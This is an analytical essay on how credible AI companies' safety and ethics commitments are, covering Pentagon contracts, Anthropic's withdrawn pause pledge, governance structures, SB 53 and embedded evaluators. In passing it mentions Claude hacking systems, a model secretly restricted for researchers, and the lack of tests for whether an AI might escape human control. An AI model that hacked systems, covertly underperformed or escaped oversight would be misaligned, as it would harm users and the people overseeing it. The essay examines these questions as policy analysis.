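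These results don't apply well to AI companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares in February, so investors' reactions to the refusal and to OpenAI's agreement can't be measured from daily share prices. Most of the stands in the studies were statements about social issues, which rarely put a large contract at risk. An event study also works best when the news is a surprise, and investors had weeks to anticipate Anthropic's refusal because the dispute had been public since January.

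Even with a listed share, unrelated price swings would make it hard to isolate how investors respond to a stand. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on November 19, 34% above the offer price (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and closed just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The next day it fell by more than 10% during a wider sell-off in AI companies (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). On November 24, in a week when Anthropic had taken no new stand, it fell another 9% and traded below $83. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) suggested that a competitor backed by Nvidia and a prominent analyst's warning might be responsible.

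Suppose the stock's daily returns, after subtracting the part explained by market movements, have a standard deviation of 6%. Researchers then couldn't distinguish an effect of 2.5% from chance in a single case, and would need to average about 22 similar events to detect it. For an effect of 0.7%, they would need about 280, which is more principled stands than any AI company will take and nearly as many as Bhagwat and colleagues collected from 149 companies.

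A share price also measures expected profit rather than approval. An investor may admire Anthropic's red lines and still sell because he expects them to reduce its earnings. By the logic of costly signals, we should expect the price to fall when a company makes a real sacrifice, and a stand that immediately raises the price was probably good business. Founders who control the shareholder vote, as Anthropic's do, can also ignore a falling price for longer than most managers can.

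The first reasonably clean test may come when the full D.C. Circuit announces whether it will rehear the Pentagon case, because investors will learn something specific about the designation at a known time. Unless other AI news breaks that day, a large abnormal price movement would show roughly how much investors think the designation matters to Anthropic's profits. A small movement would be hard to interpret, because they may already have guessed the court's decision.

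## What it costs to accept a demand or withdraw a pledge

OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, and neither has suffered a large, lasting loss that anyone can trace to that decision. Companies that withdraw a pledge seem to lose even less, often because few people notice. American law firms that settled with the Trump administration in 2025 suffered the clearest losses, with some losing clients and well-known partners.

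### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI published part of its contract on February 28, the day after it announced the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two match Anthropic's red lines.

The main clause nevertheless lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", and the limits after it mostly refer to existing law and policy. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and for careful testing, but it doesn't ban these weapons. If officials approved a fully autonomous weapon under their own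 rules, this limit might not apply, whereas OpenAI's public red line has no such exception.

The original wording on surveillance was also loose. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to permit monitoring with some constraints. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology site Techdirt, objected that the contract cited Executive Order 12333, under which intelligence agencies collect communications abroad and incidentally pick up Americans' messages. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, concluded that the published excerpt gave OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use. The excerpt also didn't mention records bought from data brokers, which were Amodei's main example of legal surveillance.

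OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the contract on March 2, after the weekend of uninstalls and protest. The new text forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans in the United States, and it expressly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The amendment closed the gap Amodei had complained about but left a smaller one, because an agency that collected Americans' records while looking for something else could say it had not done so intentionally. The published amendment did not change the weapons clause.

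A serious objection to the contract is that the government could later change the rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a looser rule would not widen what the Pentagon may do. But in the published excerpt, only the weapons directive is tied to a dated version.

The best argument for accepting the demand is that OpenAI kept more practical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs its models only on cloud servers, behind safety systems that it operates and updates, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A loosely worded limit that the supplier can monitor may protect Americans better than a strict one that it can't. But OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract, as Anthropic's would have been.

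OpenAI also appealed to principle, writing that AI companies need to work closely with the democratic process and that the people defending the country should have the best tools. It asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and to settle with Anthropic. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, as saying that OpenAI and xAI had taken the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". If Lewin was right, the companies disagreed less about surveillance and weapons than about whether a reference to existing law is enough protection.

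OpenAI's argument on weapons is less convincing. The company says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because that would require running them on the weapon itself. But a model on a distant server could choose a target and send the instruction over a data link. Keeping the model in the cloud makes this slower and easier to jam, which is a real obstacle but doesn't rule such weapons out.

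Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI is keeping its red lines, because the work is classified. The best evidence available is therefore the gap between OpenAI's public statements and the wording of the weapons clause. That gap should lower confidence in the red line on weapons more than in the one on surveillance.

### Google's looser terms

In late April, Google signed a classified deal letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. OpenAI had kept "full discretion" over its safety systems, but Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) adds that Google reportedly has no veto over how the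 Pentagon uses its models.

In February, however, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Google apparently still distinguishes between building a weapon and supplying a general model that the military can use as it likes. It said nothing about the withdrawal at the time, and the public learned of it from Bloomberg on the day Google signed the new deal. A company that refuses silently gets little credit for it, but remains free to enter the next contest without explaining itself.

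### Law firms that settled and law firms that sued

In early 2025, Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms that had employed his opponents or taken cases he disliked. The orders threatened the firms' security clearances, access to federal buildings and clients' government contracts. Like the supply chain risk designation, they worked mainly by frightening customers. Perkins Coie told a court that its 15 biggest clients all held or sought government work and brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue.

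Another target, Paul Weiss, settled within a week and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Eight more firms made similar deals, most of them before Trump had issued any order against them, bringing the total promised to $940 million. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. Each got a temporary court order within a week of being targeted, whereas Anthropic waited almost four weeks for one. By the end of June 2025, a different judge had ruled for each of the four firms. The government appealed, asked to drop the appeals in March 2026, and changed its mind the next day.

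Some clients punished the firms that settled. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that at least 11 large companies were moving work away from those firms or planning to give more to the firms that had fought. Lawyers at several companies wondered whether a firm that hadn't defended itself would fight hard for its clients. In one case, Microsoft replaced Simpson Thacher, which had settled, with Jenner & Block.

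Lawyers left too. Four prominent litigators quit Paul Weiss in May 2025 to start their own firm, and Damian Williams, the former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, left it for Jenner & Block soon afterwards. Partners often change firms for money or ambition, so not every departure was a protest. But Rachel Cohen, a junior lawyer at Skadden, resigned publicly in protest at the industry's response before her firm announced its deal.

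These are real losses, but nobody has shown that they were large compared with the firms' total business. Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins were the two highest-earning firms in the country before they settled, and they still were afterward. The firms that settled may also have lost less than they would have by suing. Susman Godfrey is a trial firm, so a reputation for fighting is good for its business. Firms that mainly handle mergers need regulators to approve their clients' deals, and the partners who bring in those deals can leave within weeks. So Susman's success doesn't show that Paul Weiss would have done well by suing.

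Some firms also gave up more by settling than they had expected. The agreements described the free work vaguely, and Trump soon suggested using it for trade negotiations and the coal industry. Several firms later did work for the Commerce Department. An any-lawful-use clause has a similar weakness, because the supplier agrees before the customer decides what it wants.

AI companies should probably expect a milder reaction from customers than the law firms got. Companies hire litigation firms partly for their willingness to oppose the government, and a firm that gives in casts doubt on that willingness. Most people who use ChatGPT to write emails don't need OpenAI to resist the Pentagon. People who tell it medical or legal secrets have more reason to care, because they may wonder how hard OpenAI would resist a demand for their conversations. The law firms are a better guide to how staff would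 react, since both industries depend on a few highly paid people whom competitors are eager to hire.

### Google drops its weapons pledge

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI principles in June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The company said the list might evolve but didn't say what would lead it to change.

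On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

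The argument has merit, because Google's competitors had already begun to work with the military, and a democracy whose best engineers won't help defend it is at a disadvantage against one-party states that can compel theirs. But it is an argument for some military work, which the 2018 principles had expressly allowed. It doesn't explain why Google needed to drop the limit on weapons altogether instead of narrowing it. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles are a poor substitute for binding law.

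Google suffered little visible penalty. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost more than 7% of its market value the next day, but the announcement is a much less likely cause than the disappointing cloud revenue and very large spending plans Alphabet reported the same afternoon. Employees complained, but no major customer is known to have left.

Google benefited 14 months later, when it could sign the Pentagon's terms without breaking a published promise. The old pledge might not have prevented the deal, because injuring people isn't the principal purpose of a general-purpose model. But it would have given the hundreds of employees who protested a better argument and made the deal harder for Google's managers to defend.

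### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew the best-known pledge in AI safety on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Within three days, it had also accepted serious risk to keep another commitment.

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3 removed that language.

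Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests had been less decisive than it hoped. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

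Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a halt.

Instead of the pause, Anthropic promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which it called "nonbinding". It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors did, and promised to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was similar. It turned some harder measures, such as protecting its models from theft by foreign states, into recommendations for the whole industry.

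People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was making commitments it couldn't later undo. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

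The wording of the policy's later versions supports Karnofsky better than the wording of the first. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any competitor about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, though only in a footnote. Williams and Freund found that many people had taken the pause for a binding commitment and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. A company that benefits when people read its promise too generously, and doesn't correct them, deserves some of the blame when they feel misled.

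Williams and Freund still came to accept the change. They thought Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the pledge and used the escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly, and that the last was the most honest. But they also described steps between a full pause and no pause, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring the board to approve the release of highly capable models, so Anthropic could have given up less.

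Their reaction also helps explain why the penalty was small. They were less worried than others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Withdrawing a promise hurts a company most among the people who trusted it, because they have more confidence to lose. Someone who put the chance of a pause at 20% can lose at most 20 points of confidence when the pledge disappears, while someone who put it at 90% can lose up to 90.

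Most of the public heard about Anthropic that week because of the Pentagon. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store four days after the company withdrew its pause pledge. The safety researchers who objected could not reach an audience that large, and few of the new users probably knew about the withdrawal.

### A policy that lasted two days

Anthropic gave way to its critics much faster in June. It had quietly limited what Fable 5 would do for researchers using the model to develop competing AI systems. By June 11, two days after the release, it was abandoning the policy, as Dent reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (2026).

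Anthropic probably gained more credibility than it lost by giving way. It had never publicly defended the restriction as a principle, so reversing it didn't mean abandoning a public stand. The secrecy did the damage, because researchers who can't tell whether a model is running at full capability or has been secretly restricted can't rely on any result obtained with it, and may reasonably wonder what other hidden limits there are. Reversing the policy repaired some of that damage, but it couldn't restore the belief that Anthropic would have disclosed the restriction unprompted.

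The episode weakens one argument for admiring firmness in general, because Anthropic would have looked resolute but been wrong if it had kept the restriction. Its decision to drop the restriction is almost no evidence of whether it would give up its red lines, since keeping the restriction would have brought only a small commercial advantage and Anthropic lost little by dropping it.

### How rarely anyone checks

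Famous reversals are a poor sample because people study them for the attention they attracted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* more systematically examined promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. The researchers divided eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than news reports or leaks, showed that the answer was yes.

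OpenAI scored highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%, with an average of 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company may have excellent security and sensibly decline to describe it, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Apple also had less than six months between signing and the cut-off, compared with almost a year and a half for OpenAI. The low scores still matter, because a company that breaks a promise outsiders can't check risks little embarrassment. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalties for breaking them.

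Climate pledges provide better evidence on what happens after a failure. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions were due in 2020. About 60% met their targets, 88 companies (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them. The press covered only three of the 88 failures. The researchers found no significant change in the share prices, media coverage or environmental ratings of companies that missed their targets, and shareholders didn't respond with more environmental proposals.

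When the companies first announced the targets, however, their coverage and ratings had improved. A company could therefore benefit from making a promise and face almost no penalty for failing to keep it. If managers expect this, even those who don't intend to keep a promise will make one, and observers can't tell from the promise which managers intend to keep it.

The pandemic may have distracted reporters in 2020 and early 2021, and a climate target set a decade earlier is easy to forget. Anthropic's critics, by contrast, were analysing its new policy within days. But they are a small group that mostly watches the same few companies. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, and some of those could probably delete a sentence from theirs without anyone noticing for months. Even Anthropic is becoming harder to follow, because it revised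 its policy four more times between late February and July 8. It published a marked-up comparison with each version it lists, which makes the changes easier to find, but critics still have to read each one.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October, after Anthropic's response to the outcry over its leaked draft bill, Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done in the past year that troubled him. Amodei replied on October 21 with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a real commercial cost. He wrote that his list would "far outweigh" Calvin's.

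Mowshowitz published both. Sorted by subject, they hardly meet:

| Subject | Calvin's complaints | Amodei's sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of development | An in-house chip team; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research; a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Delaying Mythos |
| Safety rules and safeguards | RSP version 3; a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Very strict biological safeguards |
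| Legislation | The draft bill | Support for California's SB 53 safety law; a policy essay; support for export controls |
| Candour | A letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Long reports on its models |
| Customers and government | — | Refusing the Pentagon; refusing Chinese-owned companies |
| Use of profits | — | Giving 5% of its shares to a public-benefit fund |

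Amodei described the chips, the computing deals and the spending on AI research as ordinary business that predated his call to slow frontier AI development. He defended the changes to the safety rules by arguing that Anthropic needed flexibility, and accepted that it could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act as it did.

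The delay of Mythos is Amodei's best answer to criticism of Anthropic's pace. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had models of this class in February and kept them from general release until June. The full delay was therefore about four months, roughly twice the time between the public announcement and the release. He thought it had probably used up "a significant chunk" of the company's lead. But a developer can hold a model back from customers and still use it to build the next one, so a late release doesn't answer Calvin's complaint, which was mainly about how fast Anthropic develops AI.

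### Whether a sacrifice makes up for a retreat elsewhere

Amodei's list is fair evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety, but weaker evidence that the company would stop training a dangerous model. Its strength on the second point depends on whether companies that care about one of these commitments usually care about the other.

Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that a company cares about limiting surveillance and a 50% chance that it cares about slowing down when AI becomes dangerous. The company refuses a government's surveillance terms, which raises the first probability to 82%, as in the earlier example. Later it withdraws its promise to slow down. Assume that 20% of companies that care about slowing down withdraw such a promise, perhaps for good reasons, and that 70% of those that don't care withdraw it.

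If the two values have nothing to do with each other, the refusal leaves the second belief at 50%. If they usually go together, so that 80% of companies that care about surveillance also care about slowing down and only 20% of the others do, the refusal raises it to 69%. The withdrawal then lowers it in both cases:

| The observer's belief that the company cares about | If the values are unrelated | If they usually go together |
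|---|---|---|
| Slowing down, after the refusal | 50% | 69% |
| Slowing down, after the withdrawal | 22% | 39% |
| Surveillance, after the withdrawal | 82% | 69% |

Even with a strong link, the sacrifice makes up for only part of the retreat. The observer ends at 39%, better than 22% but below the 50% he started with. The link also works in the other direction. Giving up one promise lowers his confidence in the other from 82% to 69%, so a company can't expect people to judge its general character by its good deeds but not by its retreats.

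The figures are invented, and nobody knows how strong the link is among AI companies. The timing of events in 2026 suggests it may be modest, since Anthropic gave up the pause pledge and defended its red lines in the same week. Its managers evidently did not see keeping all of the company's public commitments as a single principle.

A sacrifice on the same subject is much better evidence. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next frontier system by at least six weeks while engineers improved its safeguards, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Delaying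 training is more expensive than pausing releases, and closer to what the old policy had promised.

Anthropic's delay went further than its October statement to investors, which said it would not slow down alone. OpenAI wrote within hours that it had taken a similar step with its own next model, so the delay may put Anthropic at little disadvantage. If Anthropic knew beforehand what OpenAI would do, the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do by itself.

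The delay doesn't restore the pledge either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. The old policy tied a halt to particular capabilities and missing safeguards, whereas this version depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot test.

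### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

Companies should sometimes change their promises. A safety policy written in 2023 for chatbots would be a bad guide for models that work unsupervised for days, and a company that never revised it would be careless. Observers can ask four questions about a change without having to guess at anyone's motives.

If a company announces a change to a pledge months before relying on it, critics can object while objecting is still useful, and customers or staff who relied on the old promise can leave. The worst case is a change that outsiders discover for themselves. Google and Anthropic fell between these two cases, publishing their explanations together with the new text.

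One question is whether the company said beforehand what would change its mind, since a reason given in advance is hard to tailor to its later convenience. Anthropic did so in part. Since the second version of its policy, it had said that competitors' behaviour might lead it to loosen its safeguards, but it argued that the tests were too ambiguous only when it made the change. Google's statement that its list "may evolve" is uninformative because it would have fitted any revision.

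How much scrutiny a revision needs depends on who gains from it. A revision that costs the company money needs little, and Anthropic's retreat over Fable 5 also needed little because it helped outside researchers and some of its competitors. A revision needs a great deal of scrutiny when it frees a company from a promise just as keeping it becomes expensive. It may still be honest, because if a safeguard really is impossible for one company to build, the promise to build it will become expensive and unrealistic at the same moment.

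It is usually most useful to ask what replaces the promise, because the new text contains the answer. An observer can test that text by trying to describe an event in the next year that would clearly violate it. Google promises "appropriate" human oversight, and it is hard to imagine the company admitting that its oversight was not appropriate. Anthropic's duty to publish risk reports on a schedule is easy to check, although the company largely judges their contents itself.

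| | Google's weapons pledge (2025) | Anthropic's promise to pause (2026) | OpenAI's surveillance terms (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | None | None |
| Reason given beforehand | No | In part | No |
| Who gains | Google, which can seek more military work | Anthropic, which can keep up with competitors | Americans whose data brokers sell |
| What replaced the old text | A vaguer principle | Scheduled reports, non-binding goals and a few firm minimums | A more specific prohibition |

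OpenAI's amendment fails two of the four tests but is still plainly an improvement, so a company shouldn't lose credibility merely for changing its terms in a hurry. Google's change does badly on all four. Anthropic's is the hardest to judge, though its own reports may eventually provide the evidence. If one of them concludes that the risk from its models is unacceptably high and Anthropic releases the next model anyway, the revision will have removed a promise that would have bound the company when it was needed.

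## Arrangements that make a stand harder to abandon

A company that wants people to believe its next promise can make that promise difficult or expensive to break. By December 2026, AI companies had several arrangements for doing this, ranging from contract clauses to a trust that elects directors. Most help leaders who want to keep a stand, but few would stop leaders who had changed their minds. Only contract terms and technical restrictions deal directly with Anthropic's two red lines.

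Useful questions for comparing these arrangements are what each one binds, who can undo it, what they would lose by doing so, and whether outsiders would notice.

### Contract terms and technical restrictions

A contract term binds the customer more than the supplier. If the Pentagon signs a clause against mass domestic surveillance, it has promised not to use the model that way, but the supplier hasn't promised anyone that it will keep insisting on the clause. They can delete it whenever they both agree. OpenAI and the Pentagon tightened their surveillance terms three days after announcing their deal. They could loosen them just as quickly, and outsiders might never see the new text. A company that publishes a clause takes a greater risk, because it must later publish the replacement or explain why it won't.

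Suppliers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks, or run it on their own servers behind systems that block forbidden requests. These restrictions can work even when the customer wants to break the rule. But the supplier can remove them in the next version, and Google has already agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. The June presidential memo requires government approval before a supplier changes a model that troops depend on, which could also stop the supplier from tightening a restriction after delivery.

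### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's public benefit status gives its directors a duty that few people can enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the government used Claude to surveil an American, that person could not sue the directors for breaching this duty. The status mostly protects directors from investors who complain that a refusal has cost them money.

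The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) called it the company's main innovation. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the four current trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

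Anthropic's trustees can't order the company to keep a promise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the S-1 explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. If the directors gave up a red line, the trustees could replace the directors they had chosen, but by then the company might already have signed a contract that crossed it.

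The trustees' majority on the board has also lapsed at least once, when they left a seat empty for months. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an anonymous LessWrong post, concludes from the company's charter that one of the trust's board seats had been empty since May and was still empty on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, who could break a tie as chief executive.

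The founders' voting power is newer. Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders hold the share through a separate company. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, Lichtenberg explains, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

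This structure strongly protects a refusal from investor pressure. Shareholders who thought the red lines too expensive could sell their shares but could not vote the founders out. It also makes a takeover by owners with different values less likely. But the Class F share doesn't oblige the founders to refuse anything, and if they gave in, investors who supported the red lines could not outvote them either.

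Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that rewriting the structure would require several groups to agree. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it may be a weak check on founders whom the staff support. OpenAI's board had a similar problem in November 2023. It dismissed Altman, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a disagreement about safety, so the episode did not test a safety principle. It did show that a board may be unable to make a dismissal last, despite its legal power, when the staff prefer the person it dismissed.

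In October 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI presumably can't rewrite that agreement alone, which makes it harder to undo than an internal policy. It is uncertain whether the committee would use this power, since Altman or his delegate normally decides on releases and many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much.

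### California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, turns some of a company's own safety promises into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The law also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

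The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, so the publicity and documents a lawsuit would bring out are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework and comply with the weaker version, as long as it explains the change. The law may encourage vague frameworks, because they are harder to violate. Anthropic also keeps the framework it publishes under the law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it treats as voluntary. California therefore had little basis for enforcing the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February.

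SB 53 does not help with the red lines, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Congress could also override the law. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, but the draft federal bill it circulated this autumn would have replaced some state rules on the same subjects.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators make it more likely that outsiders will find out if a company breaks a promise, though they can't stop the company from breaking it. In September, Amodei promised to give such evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with access like that of an employee. The team's six members use company equipment and office space, according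 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can remove confidential information from them, but METR may tell readers when this has happened and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

Three weeks later, METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic was able to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's judgement.

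The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. Anthropic also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more confident than the company was.

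In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in an amended S-1 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the cause.

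METR's position is much weaker than a bank examiner's, because the law keeps examiners in place and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made this objection in September and added that METR had too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's November reports are some evidence that these ties would not keep it quiet. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, but a company that wanted to be rid of METR could instead answer its questions slowly.

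In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Having four assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to silence criticism by falling out with one. But both companies now depend partly on METR, a small organisation that would find it awkward to lose access to either.

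An honest evaluator with full access may still lack a reliable test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that people were talking about verifying and auditing as if the science were further along than it was. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to prove false. It is therefore much easier for an evaluator to establish that a company ran the test it had promised than to establish that the model is safe.

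### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 asks every signatory for an outside evaluator. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
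- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

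Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties. A company could appoint a friendly auditor, keep the findings private and still claim to comply. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Congress had not done so by early December. Anthropic's draft bill would have made outside evaluation a legal duty, but it drew so much criticism that the company promised to revise it.

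The government could still punish a signatory informally. In June it had forced two Anthropic models offline with a single letter. Any company that embarrassed Trump by ignoring the accord would have to consider that he might do something similar, though the threat would weaken if he lost interest in the subject.

Most of the signatories had made promises like these before. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Nvidia joined that September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The scores for 16 companies showed that their later disclosures about keeping those commitments were patchy.

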